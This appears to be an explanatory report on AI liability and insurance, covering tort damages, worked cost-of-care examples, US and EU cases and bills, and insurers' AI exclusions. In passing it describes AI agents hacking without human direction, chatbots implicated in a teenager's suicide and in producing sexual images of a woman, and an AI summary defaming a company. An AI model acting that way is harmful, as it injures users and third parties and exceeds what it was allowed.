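# Can AI risk management be a viable industry? Liability, insurance and the limits of market incentives for catastrophic risk

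## How could the threat of paying damages create paid work in AI safety?

AI risk management means finding out how an AI system could cause harm and making that harm less likely or less costly. It includes testing a model before release, monitoring it in use, and arranging in advance who will pay if something goes wrong. The work is divided between frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models (OpenAI and Anthropic, for example), and deployers, which use someone else's AI system in their own work or products, such as a bank with a chatbot or a clinic whose software drafts patient notes.

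Governments and charities can pay for AI safety work, but a long tradition in law and economics points to another payer, the company that would otherwise owe money to the people it harms. In October 2026 Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* described a political dispute in the United States over whether to shield AI developers from liability. Opponents of a shield argue that developers manage their risks because they are exposed to liability.

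### Torts and damages

Under tort law, a person who suffers harm can make whoever caused it pay damages, even without a contract between them. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) gives the example of a surgeon who amputates the wrong leg. In the United States, tort law is mostly state law, and judges developed most of its principles case by case. Its purposes are to compensate victims, punish wrongdoers and deter harm, and the argument about AI safety rests mainly on deterrence.

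Under negligence, a company owes damages only if it failed to take reasonable care. The person suing has to prove that the company owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury the law recognises. Under strict liability, a company has to pay for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Negligence is the usual rule, and courts apply strict liability mainly to especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives. In the United States, a version of strict liability also covers sellers of defective products.

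The usual award is compensatory damages, which cover the claimant's loss. Someone who negligently does $3,000 of damage to a neighbour's property may have to pay the neighbour $3,000. Punitive damages are an additional sum meant to punish or deter, and courts reserve them for particularly bad conduct.

Economists like damages because they make companies bear external costs, meaning costs that fall on people outside a transaction. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an interview with Filan, Weil, a law professor at Touro University, gives the example of OpenAI selling a customer a product that may injure a third person, a risk the price didn't reflect. Weil sees another advantage in liability. A regulator has to know which precautions to require, and he doubts that anyone knows this yet for advanced AI. Liability leaves companies, which have most of the expertise, to find out. It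 therefore creates customers for any safety work that lowers the damages a company expects to pay, rather than just for a particular test that a rule prescribes.

### How much care a company will buy

The standard model of that expected bill is short. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, a survey by a Harvard economist, writes *x* for what a company spends on care, *p(x)* for the probability of an accident given that spending, and *h* for the harm, which the company must pay in full as damages. The company chooses *x* to make this sum as small as possible:

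x + p(x)h

Spending more on care reduces expected damages, but each extra dollar buys less safety than the one before. The company therefore stops when one more dollar would reduce expected damages by exactly one dollar. Under strict liability, this is also the best level of spending for society, because the company bears the full cost of both care and harm.

A business that uses an AI system to advise its customers might face a 2% chance each year of a $5 million claim, an expected cost of $100,000 a year. If a testing firm offers to halve that chance by finding and fixing faults for $40,000 a year, the business would save $50,000 in expected damages and come out $10,000 ahead, so it would buy the testing. A second round at the same price would halve the chance again but save only $25,000, so the business would not buy it.

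| Yearly spending on testing | Chance of the claim | Expected damages | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 2% | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| $40,000 | 1% | $50,000 | $90,000 |
| $80,000 | 0.5% | $25,000 | $105,000 |

The business declines the second round because it costs $40,000 and saves only $25,000. It would also have declined the first if the likely claim had been below $4 million, because halving the chance would then have saved less than the price. The testers' sales therefore depend on what a court would award, even if the quality of their work stays the same.

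Negligence has a similar effect. If courts set the standard of care at the model's recommended level, a company owes full damages only if it falls short of that standard. In the example, the business pays $40,000 if it tests and an expected $100,000 if it doesn't, so it has a stronger reason to test than under strict liability. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed much the same comparison as a formula, under which leaving out a precaution is negligent when the precaution costs less than the expected harm it would prevent.

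But negligence has gaps that strict liability doesn't. The careful business still causes $50,000 a year of expected harm, which its victims bear. Because the business pays none of this, its prices don't include the cost, and it sells more of the risky service than it should. Courts also have to see what care a company took before they can judge it. *Liability for accidents* (Shavell, 2008) mentions research and development as something a negligence standard would struggle to include. This could be a serious omission for AI, because a developer might satisfy a court by running the customary tests and have no legal reason to pay for the research that would produce better ones.

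But a company that doesn't know how much care a court will require may pay for more than the optimal amount in the model, to make sure it meets the standard.

This assumes that the people harmed find out who harmed them, and sue. If only half of them do, the expected bill in the example falls to $50,000 and testing reduces it by only $25,000, so the business no longer buys the testing. Shavell's remedy is to divide the damages by the probability that the injurer has to pay, so a harm of $5 million would lead to an award of $10 million. This is the main economic case for punitive damages. A company can also avoid paying part of the damages if it is judgment-proof, meaning that it has too few assets and too little insurance to cover what it may owe.

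Liability is less necessary when the people harmed are a company's own customers. If customers knew exactly how risky each product was, they would pay less for the risky ones, and sellers would take care in order to protect their prices. But few buyers of AI systems can know that much, and people outside the sale can't put the same pressure on sellers because they aren't paying for the product.

### What insurance does to the incentive

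Most businesses would rather not carry a 2% chance of losing $5 million, so they buy liability insurance. In the model, a fair premium equals *p(x)h*, the expected damages, though real premiums also have to cover the insurer's overheads and profit. The business in the example would pay $100,000 a year without testing and $50,000 with it, provided that the insurer can observe the testing and believes it reduces the risk. Insurance then preserves the full incentive to test, and arguably makes it easier to act on, because it replaces a remote possibility of loss with a regular annual expense.

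If the insurer can't observe the testing, the premium is the same either way, so a fully insured business gains nothing financially by spending $40,000 on it. The result is moral hazard, where a business takes less care because someone else will bear the loss. Insurers usually respond by leaving part of the loss with the policyholder, but this can be a weak incentive. A business that must bear the first $1 million of any claim saves only $10,000 a year in expected costs by testing. It would have to bear more than $4 million of the $5 million loss before testing saved more than it cost.

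An insurer that wants careful customers has to check what they do. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists methods it can use: setting premiums by individual risk, monitoring policyholders, making cover conditional on particular safety practices, and refusing claims from those who break the terms. Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that insures AI, and so has an interest in the answer. Legal scholars disagree about how often these methods outweigh the moral hazard that insurance creates. But the methods create paid work fairly directly, because someone has to assess and monitor the customers.

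### Who earns the money

The company could spend the $40,000 on its own engineers, who test systems and monitor them in use. It could also hire an outside firm that sells AI assurance, which is testing, auditing and certifying AI systems for someone who relies on the result. A report from Imperial College London found that specialist companies, diversified firms and AI developers themselves sell assurance, offering both advice and technical tools.

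The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* counted over 524 companies supplying AI assurance in the UK, with about £1.01 billion of gross value added in 2024 (roughly, the value of their sales minus the cost of the goods and services they bought to produce them). *What is AI assurance*, from BCS, the British professional body for computing, puts their workforce at around 12,572 people. These numbers are substantial for a young industry, but the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) called the landscape fragmented and the work largely ad hoc.

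Insurers earn premiums and create work for testers. According to the Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, published in October 2026, insurers often decide whether to write an AI policy by running simulations of how likely the system is to make errors, which amounts to an audit. They also ask the customer for evidence. Mondaq's *Insuring AI* mentions testing protocols, performance monitoring and audit trails, which the policyholder must pay somebody to produce. AIUC sells testing and insurance together. Fortune (2025) described its plan to offer a safety standard, independent audits that try to make an AI agent fail, and insurance priced according to how safe the agent is. Such a policy might cover losses from an AI sales agent accidentally exposing customers' personal data.

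Lawyers take a large share of the spending that liability creates. Shavell cites estimates that administering the liability system costs a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim, mostly in legal expenses and the parties' time. In a more recent example, Lawfare reports a 2015 study of data breaches by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, which found that the average breached company spent $1.07 million on legal costs and $990,000 on detecting and investigating the breach.

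Some of that legal spending competes with spending on safety. A company facing expected damages of *p(x)h* can reduce them by lowering the chance of harm or by lowering the chance that it has to pay for harm. The financial benefit is the same. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, concedes that for liability insurers "sometimes lawyers are a safer investment than investments in safety." In cyber insurance, for example, lawyers supplied by insurers have sometimes stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the company that was attacked, for fear of creating evidence of negligence. This reduces the company's legal risk but leaves it knowing less about how to prevent the next attack.

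### What would make the industry viable

To be a viable industry, AI risk management needs recurring revenue from buyers who gain by lowering their own expected losses. The business in the example is such a buyer. It faces the 2% risk again each year, probably in a new form because the underlying model has changed, so the testing firm can expect to sell to it again.

Grants and public money fall outside the definition. UK Parliament's *Roadmap to trusted third-party AI assurance*, a ministerial statement, presents the British government's AI Assurance Innovation Fund as a way to ready the market for rapid developments in AI. The fund may well pay for useful work, but a firm that lives on it depends on a minister's priorities, and its income is weak evidence of whether any customer finds safety worth buying. The British supplier count needs the same caution, because we can't tell from the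 number of firms and the value they add why their customers pay. The government's projection of £18.8 billion by 2035 also depends on removing barriers to the adoption of AI.

The definition also covers, indirectly, a supplier that buys safety work only because its customers insist on it, since the customers are trying to avoid a loss. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says business customers routinely turn away suppliers who cannot prove they have the relevant insurance. If the insurer requires safeguards, the supplier pays for them to win the contract.

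Under the model, such a buyer has reason to pay to manage a risk only if the harm could cost it money, which requires that someone could sue, win and collect. A $5 million claim against a solvent business easily meets that condition. The incentive weakens once a harm exceeds what the company could ever pay, and it disappears at human extinction because there would be no humans left to sue, as the Bloomberg columnist Levine (2025) pointed out in *AI Insurance Is Expensive*.

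## Which AI harms can courts make companies pay for today?

American courts mostly judge AI harms by law that predates AI. Congress has passed no general statute on who pays when an AI system harms someone, so claimants have to sue for negligence, product liability, defamation or copyright infringement. The best-known cases concern copied books, false statements and the deaths of individual users. Courts haven't yet had to deal with a catastrophe. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that none of the incidents that leading AI companies had recently disclosed involved more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths.

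### What a claimant must prove

A negligence claim over AI requires the usual elements of duty, breach, injury and causation, according to *Panel* (Keith, 2026), a report on a congressional discussion of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own).

CSIS mentions a suit against OpenAI by the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. To win a negligence claim, they would have to show that OpenAI owed him a duty of care, that it failed to take precautions a reasonable company would have taken, and that those precautions would probably have saved him. The loss is clear, but causation is hard to prove because OpenAI can point to other possible causes in his life. The standard of care is also hard to establish, because chatbots of this kind are only four years old and courts have few earlier cases to follow.

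Agents make it harder to determine who caused a harm, because the developer trains the model and the deployer decides what to use it for. *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) quotes a researcher who calls it "unsettled" whether developers must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share the responsibility. A developer has a better argument that somebody else should pay if a user tells an agent to do something wrong, or if several people have modified an open model.

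The main US hacking statute gives victims little help, because it requires proof of intent and an AI agent acting on its own may have none that a court would recognise. In *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Weil, now at the University of Houston, warns that an agent could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, yet nobody would be liable. If nobody is liable, the company has no expected damages to reduce, even if it is solvent and the victim is easy to identify.

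Since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself in California by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). This slightly raises expected damages for harms of every size, but claimants still have to prove the rest of their case.

Under product liability, a claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness, only that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. Barnes & Thornburg's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026) describes a suit against xAI by a woman who alleges that its chatbot turned photographs of her into sexually explicit images at users' request. She sued the company but not the users. Her claims include defective design (a flaw in every copy), defective manufacture (a departure from the intended design) and failure to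 warn, as well as negligence and public nuisance.

Design defects are likely to matter most for a chatbot, because all users get much the same model. Claimants in design cases often have to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. If a rival's chatbot reliably ended conversations about suicide and referred the user to a person who could help, the parents suing OpenAI could offer that as their alternative. But a court would ask what the safer design would have cost and whether the product would still have worked, which repeats much of the negligence inquiry.

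A court also has to accept that an AI model is a product. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI rules and has written a model liability bill, complains that courts are unsure about this and that developers exploit the doubt. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a case about a chatbot and a teenager's death, the court let a product liability claim go ahead, as UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* reports. The ruling didn't establish that the chatbot was defective. According to the same article, AI fits product law badly because a system can change after release, and because data providers, developers and deployers may all have contributed to what it does.

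These doubts reduce a company's expected damages, just as victims who never sue do. If a claimant has a 50% chance of persuading a court that a chatbot is a product, the expected damages from a claim that depends on that point fall by half.

### Section 230 and text that a model writes

Since 1996, internet companies have had a strong defence against many such claims in Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public* (Schonander and MacCarthy, 2026) says it is generally acknowledged that this protection doesn't extend to generative AI, because it covers other people's speech and an AI company has at least partly produced what its model writes.

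Section 230 would normally protect Google if its search results link to somebody else's false article, but Google is much closer to being the author if its own model writes a false sentence at the top of the page. A company could still argue that its model merely repeated what a user had posted elsewhere, and that argument is stronger the closer the text is to a quotation. So although Section 230 is widely read as not covering AI output, courts could still narrow that reading.

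Claimants have begun to get round Section 230 even where it applies. Schonander and MacCarthy point to recent social media decisions in which courts allowed claims about addictive or dangerous design rather than what users had written. A chatbot maker would therefore be unwise to rely on Section 230 in a case about how its product keeps a vulnerable person talking.

### What the cases are worth

The largest sum comes from copyright. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle with authors over pirated copies of their books. CSIS reports that Anthropic is paying from its own balance sheet. The New York Times and a group of authors are also suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. Copyright claims grow quickly because US law allows damages for each registered work without proof of loss, and a training dataset can hold hundreds of thousands of works.

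Such a payment gives developers a strong reason to check where their training data came from, but no particular reason to test whether a model helps with a cyberattack or encourages a suicidal teenager. The settlement also shows that a frontier developer can pay a ten-figure sum and stay in business, which matters for the argument in Illinois described below.

It is harder to find out how much companies pay in wrongful death and self-harm cases. Schonander and MacCarthy wrote in June 2026 that suits against AI companies for defamation and wrongful death were under way and that one had ended in a settlement. Settlement terms are often private, and other developers then learn little about what a future death would cost them. These cases bear more directly on safety than copyright cases do, because they concern precautions that a testing firm could check, such as whether a chatbot recognises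 a crisis late in a long conversation.

Wolf River Electric, a solar panel installer, sued Google for defamation after an AI-generated box at the top of Google's search results stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company over deceptive sales practices. According to Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, the company claims that errors of this kind cost it $24 million in sales in 2024, and it is asking for $110 million, more than four times that amount. A defamation claimant has to show that the defendant made a false and damaging statement about it to other people, with at least some degree of fault, so Google can contest both its fault and the link to the lost customers. But even $24 million would be a large award for one false paragraph, and Google's search engine generates many paragraphs that could contain similar errors.

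AI lawsuits are becoming more common. CSIS quotes figures showing that the cumulative number of US lawsuits over generative AI rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025, and by 137% in the last year of that period. The figures come from Testudo Global, which sells AI insurance and so gains if businesses worry about being sued. A 978% rise means nearly eleven times as many suits, but the starting number must have been small, and a cumulative total can't fall even in a year with few new suits. Because the count also includes both strong and weak claims, it is decent evidence that companies should expect to spend more on lawyers, but weaker evidence of what they will pay in damages.

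### How the rules may change

The table shows the latest known status of the main rules and proposals. "Any size" refers to what a company would owe, which may be more than it could pay.

| Rule | Latest status | Expected damages | Harms affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump administration's liability policy | Statements and warnings, October 2026 | Little change so far | Harms that existing law covers |
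| CLAIM Act, US House | Draft, October 2026 | Would rise | Harm to third parties, any size |
| AI Agent Accountability Act, US Senate | Announced, October 2026 | Would rise | Hacking by agents, any size |
| AI LEAD Act, US Senate | Introduced, September 2025 | Would rise | Harm from defective AI, any size |
| Illinois SB 3444 | In committee, April 2026 | Would fall | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage |
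| Illinois SB 3261 | Before the legislature, April 2026 | Would rise | Harm to individual children |
| FRONTIER Act, US House | Under revision, November 2026 | Little direct change | Mainly affects disclosure and audit rules |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Applies from 9 December 2026 | Rises | Injury, property damage and data loss suffered by individuals |
| EU AI Liability Directive | Withdrawn, 2025 | No rise | Harm caused through fault |

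The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, both argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reported in September that Bessent had also refused to let the government shield AI companies from liability. On 9 October the administration's new Super Intelligence Force warned developers to disclose incidents and remedy any harm, but it did not specify the consequences of failing to do so. Jay Clayton, who runs the force, said of products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible," according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

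Those statements don't change what a claimant has to prove. If existing law makes nobody pay for some agent harms, official support for that law doesn't change that. The policy could still make a broad immunity for developers slightly less likely, because an administration that has promised to hold them responsible would find it awkward to sign one. The task force has 120 days from 4 October, until early February 2027, to make recommendations.

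Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*) and would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. Under negligence law, victims bear the harm that remains after reasonable care. The Act would make developers pay for that harm, giving them a reason to look for further precautions. Writing from a practising lawyer's perspective, Hawthorne asks in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk from agents.

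Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have a narrower bill on hacking, the AI Agent Accountability Act. Developers would face civil and criminal liability for failing to put reasonable safeguards on an agent they knew, or had reason to know, could hack, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Businesses that knowingly run an agent would be liable if it recklessly caused damage. This partly solves the intent problem, because the court could examine what the company knew instead of what the agent intended. A developer with reasonable safeguards would owe nothing under the bill, so it would add less to expected damages than the CLAIM Act would.

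The older AI LEAD Act would settle whether AI is a product. It would let individuals, groups of claimants and government lawyers sue developers for defective design or failure to warn. It would also help claimants who can't identify the fault inside a model, which could matter a good deal for systems whose own developers often can't explain a particular output. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that a court could infer a defect if the incident was of a kind that ordinarily results from one and wasn't caused solely by something else.

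A discussion draft from Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, has similar provisions. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) reports that the draft would also bar enforcement of contract terms that unreasonably limit liability, and repeal Section 230 after two years. The draft would raise expected damages for injuries of all sizes, including smaller ones such as reputational harm.

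Senator Cynthia Lummis, by contrast, has proposed a bill that would protect developers from liability when licensed professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, use their tools. To qualify, developers would have to publish key design specifications and a model card (a summary of how a model works and performs), according to PYMNTS. The bill would lower developers' expected damages for fairly ordinary harms, such as an injury to a patient whose doctor relied on an AI system's advice. The doctor could still be liable, so some of the incentive to prevent harm would move to someone less able to fix the model.

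The November 2026 elections gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January. The party is preparing bills on company liability, according to a Reuters report relayed in EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), but President Trump can veto them. The law firm Crowell & Moring calls the scope and timing of any new laws uncertain in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). That seems right, although liability is one of the few AI policies that Hawley, Trahan and the Treasury Secretary all claim to favour.

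### A shield for the largest harms

Illinois Senate Bill 3444 would protect developers from liability for very large harms, which it calls "critical harms", if they hadn't acted intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report before releasing the model. According to PPC Land (2026), a critical harm is the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. It must also result either from someone creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon with the model's help, or from the model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a human did it.

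OpenAI backed the bill, arguing for consistent rules across the country and saying that the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed it. The legal scholar Anat Lior, quoted in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), said that a company's state of mind typically doesn't matter when it engages in highly dangerous activities, and that intent would be very hard to prove in a case involving AI. Munis also found no means of enforcing the safety plan that companies would have to publish.

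Once a developer had published its documents under SB 3444, the threat of damages would give it reason to pay for precautions against disasters below the threshold but not above it. Suppose an agent acting alone has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $900 million of property damage through its developer's negligence. The developer's expected damages are $900,000 a year. If the damage would instead be $1.1 billion, expected damages would be $1.1 million a year under ordinary law but zero under SB 3444.

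The shield would begin at harms of about $1 billion, which a frontier developer can pay for and so has a financial reason to avoid. Anthropic, for example, has agreed to pay $1.5 billion over pirated books. A defender of the bill could reply that damages do little to prevent catastrophes anyway, because no company could pay for the worst of them, so the state gives up very little in return for published safety plans. That argument has some force for a harm of $1 trillion but is weak for a harm of $1 billion.

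The bill may not survive in this form. Its sponsor, Senator Bill Cunningham, wrote in April that the final version was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping liability relief. An advocate at the Secure AI project, which opposes the bill, gave it a slim chance of passing and cited a poll in which 90% of Illinois respondents rejected exempting AI companies from liability. At the time, the bill had a committee deadline of 24 April.

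Anthropic supported a rival bill, SB 3261. Munis reports that it would make developers liable if a model caused a child severe emotional distress, injury or death, including through self-harm. It would also require a public safety plan and incident reports for catastrophic risks, defined as incidents that could kill or seriously injure 50 or more people. So the bill would raise expected damages for harm to individual children but leave damages for catastrophes to existing tort law, which is a better deterrent than immunity.

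Elsewhere, most state activity concerns smaller harms. Law360's *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability, Insurance Risk* (2026) describes bills that would let people sue over intimate deepfakes, including a New York proposal that would allow punitive damages. According to Munis, Weil has also helped legislators in New York and Rhode Island with bills that would increase developers' liability.

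### Would federal law override the states?

Tort law is mostly state law, so Congress could reduce expected damages nationwide by passing a law that overrides state law, which is called preemption. A ten-year moratorium proposed in 2025 would have stopped states from placing "legal impediments" on AI, including through liability rules, but the Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1.

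Later proposals have mostly left tort law alone. In June 2026, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte released a draft bill that would, for three years, override state laws specifically regulating the development of AI models. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) notes that the bill would preserve state laws of general applicability, which should include ordinary negligence. It is less clear whether the bill would preserve a state statute written only for AI developers, such as one making them strictly liable, and companies would have a strong reason to argue that such a statute regulated development.

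Their FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, is narrower. It would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but would keep generally applicable law (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Trahan proposed in November to let stronger state laws stand as well, but Obernolte hasn't signed on (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Neither version would change the size of an award much. The disclosure rules could still help claimants win, because a company's failure to follow its published safety plan is good evidence of a breach.

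A Senate draft bill from September could matter more. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that negotiators wanted the bill to create a federal duty of care for AI companies and override state AI laws. A duty of care would raise expected damages much more if victims could sue over a breach than if only the government could enforce it.

In December 2025, the White House also issued an executive order setting up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. This fits poorly with the administration's praise for liability, because a state law that lets the parents of an injured child sue an AI company is also a liability law. The order has probably had little effect on expected damages, since it can't by itself repeal a state statute and ordinary negligence claims don't depend on AI statutes.

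### The European Union

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, while American courts are still arguing about whether it is one. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and the new rules cover products placed on the market after that date. A claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and they can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

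The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of data, so it raises expected damages in a self-harm case, for example. A business like Wolf River would get nothing, because the directive compensates individuals and doesn't cover purely financial losses. The old rules let countries cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical defective items, at no less than €70 million. The directive removes that option, which is the important change for large harms, because a developer whose model injured thousands of Europeans could owe the whole amount. The developer may still escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though individual countries can restrict this defence.

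The companion AI Liability Directive would have made fault-based claims easier to prove. The European Commission withdrew it, and in 2025 the European Parliament declined to challenge the decision, as Riedenstein reports. Claims outside product liability, such as a suit against a business that used a sound AI system carelessly, remain under each country's law. The withdrawal doesn't remove any existing rights, but deployers' expected damages are lower than they would have been under the proposal.

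## Which AI risks will insurers cover, and how much cover can be bought?

When a business owes damages for an AI error, whether its insurer pays depends on the wording of a policy that probably doesn't mention AI. As of late 2026, insurers are preparing to rewrite those policies, and a few sell new ones designed for AI, with limits of up to about $50 million. That would cover the $5 million claim in the earlier example, but only a thirtieth of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay authors.

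### What makes a risk insurable

Insurers need to estimate how often their customers will have losses and how much those losses will cost, and they need to survive a bad year. Warehouse fires are well suited to insurance because they happen often enough for insurers to estimate their frequency, decades of claims show what they cost, and a fire in one city doesn't start fires in others.

In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at Swiss Re, set out nine criteria for whether a risk can be insured, which the industry still uses. The Geneva Association (2025), an insurance industry think tank, applied them to generative AI, which produces text, images or code.

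| Criterion | What an insurer wants | The difficulty with generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses that happen by chance | Without systematic checks, nobody can tell whether failures are random |
| Maximum possible loss | A worst case the insurer could pay for | Faulty code could disrupt many services at once |
| Average loss | A moderate typical claim | Fines and lost reputation can make it high |
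| Loss frequency | Enough losses to estimate the odds | Few records exist so far |
| Information asymmetry | To know about as much as the customer does | Customers may neglect their systems, and the riskiest are keenest to buy |
| Adequate premiums | A price that covers losses and that customers can afford | Uncertainty raises the price, especially for small firms |
| Acceptable limits | Enough cover to be worth buying | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
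| Public policy | Cover that society accepts | Some AI content is harmful or biased |
| Legal permissibility | Clear law that allows the cover | Copyright and liability law are still changing |

The Geneva Association identifies the maximum possible loss, the average loss and information asymmetry as the worst problems. CSIS reports that generative AI fails those three criteria outright, strains five others and meets one with little difficulty. Elsewhere in the paper, CSIS lists loss frequency as a failure instead of average loss, and counts six criteria as strained. The second list looks like a mistake, because the Geneva Association expects losses to become frequent enough to study in the medium term.

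The Geneva Association acknowledges that the ratings are judgments. They apply specifically to generative AI. Older systems that do one narrow job, such as classifying data, were judged fairly insurable because their errors are easier to predict.

The average loss matters because insurers base premiums on it. CSIS gives examples ranging from C$812, the cost to Air Canada of a refund policy its chatbot invented, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. It attributes them all to AI confidently generating false content, but the settlement was over pirated books. Even without the settlement, the range is enormous. Wolf River Electric is claiming $110 million from Google for defamation, which Google may never have to pay but which is more than 100,000 times the Air Canada loss.

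Testing could help most with information asymmetry, provided that the insurer can see the results. Insurers often don't know whether a customer uses AI. CSIS cites a 2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's of London insurance marketplace, which found that insurers collected little data on AI use when they sold policies.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report led by AIUC, suggests that this has made insurers complacent. In one survey, nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters (who decide which risks to accept and at what price) thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In a Deloitte survey, only one in five businesses claimed to have a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, so the underwriters may be less wrong than they look, but they had little data to support their confidence.

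### Silent AI cover

A policy provides silent AI cover if it neither names AI losses nor excludes them. Suppose a clinic has insurance against mistakes by its staff, and a doctor harms a patient by relying on a note that an AI system drafted. The insurer may have to pay, even though it never considered AI when it set the premium.

Silent cover can be fairly broad. Jones Day (2026), a law firm, lists several AI losses that ordinary policies may already cover. If regulators investigate a company for exaggerating what its AI can do, its directors' and officers' insurance may pay. If an AI logistics platform fails and disrupts a supply chain, cyber or property insurance may cover the lost business.

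Over 90% of insurers' AI exposure falls in this silent category, according to a widely quoted estimate. The Hindustan Times credits the estimate to Aon, an insurance broker, while Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, credits it to AIUC. Trout and colleagues give the figure as of March 2026 and cite another source, so AIUC may not have produced it. Three of Trout's co-authors work for Aon, which may explain why both organizations are credited.

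Trout and colleagues apply the estimate only to AI agents, but the Hindustan Times and PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* apply it to AI in general. The estimate also can't be very precise, because many insurers don't ask their customers about AI and so don't know their own exposure. Most insurance for agents is probably silent, but the true share could easily be 75%.

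Silent cover gives businesses little reason to buy testing, because testing does not lower their premiums. If the insurer excluded AI, a business would bear any losses from AI itself, so testing could be worth buying.

### The right to exclude AI

Verisk's Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional AI exclusions in January 2026. An insurer can attach them to a commercial general liability policy, the ordinary policy that pays when a business injures people, damages their property or defames them.

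According to InterWest Insurance Services, a broker, the broadest form, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (a category that includes defamation) arising out of generative AI. CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. The broker says CG 35 08 applies to policies covering harm from a business's products and completed work.

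Suppose a hardware shop's chatbot tells a customer to mix two cleaning products, and the fumes injure him. The shop's insurer could refuse to pay if the policy included CG 40 47, but not if it included only CG 40 48. If the chatbot falsely accused a rival shop of fraud, the insurer could refuse under either form.

Verisk's exclusion forms define generative AI as a machine-based system or model that is trained on data and can create content or responses, according to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. That definition could now cover a good deal of ordinary office software. Some insurers want broader exclusions. W.R. Berkley has proposed one for any "actual or alleged use" of AI, which might let it refuse a claim merely because the claimant alleged that AI was involved.

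More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS. It also cites an April report in The Information that state regulators had approved over 80% of the requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. Approval allows an insurer to use an exclusion, but a customer's existing cover continues until the insurer adds the exclusion to their policy, normally at renewal.

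AIG has the right to exclude generative AI but has said that it has no current plans to do so, and a spokesman told the Hindustan Times that it adopts Verisk's standard forms automatically. Its filing is therefore weak evidence that its customers will lose their cover. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported in July that the extent to which insurers were using the exclusions might not be clear until renewals came in, although one specialist interviewed for the article expected rapid adoption in most types of policy.

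An insurer could also threaten to apply the exclusion, then waive it for customers who show that they test their systems. That would be better for testers than silent cover.

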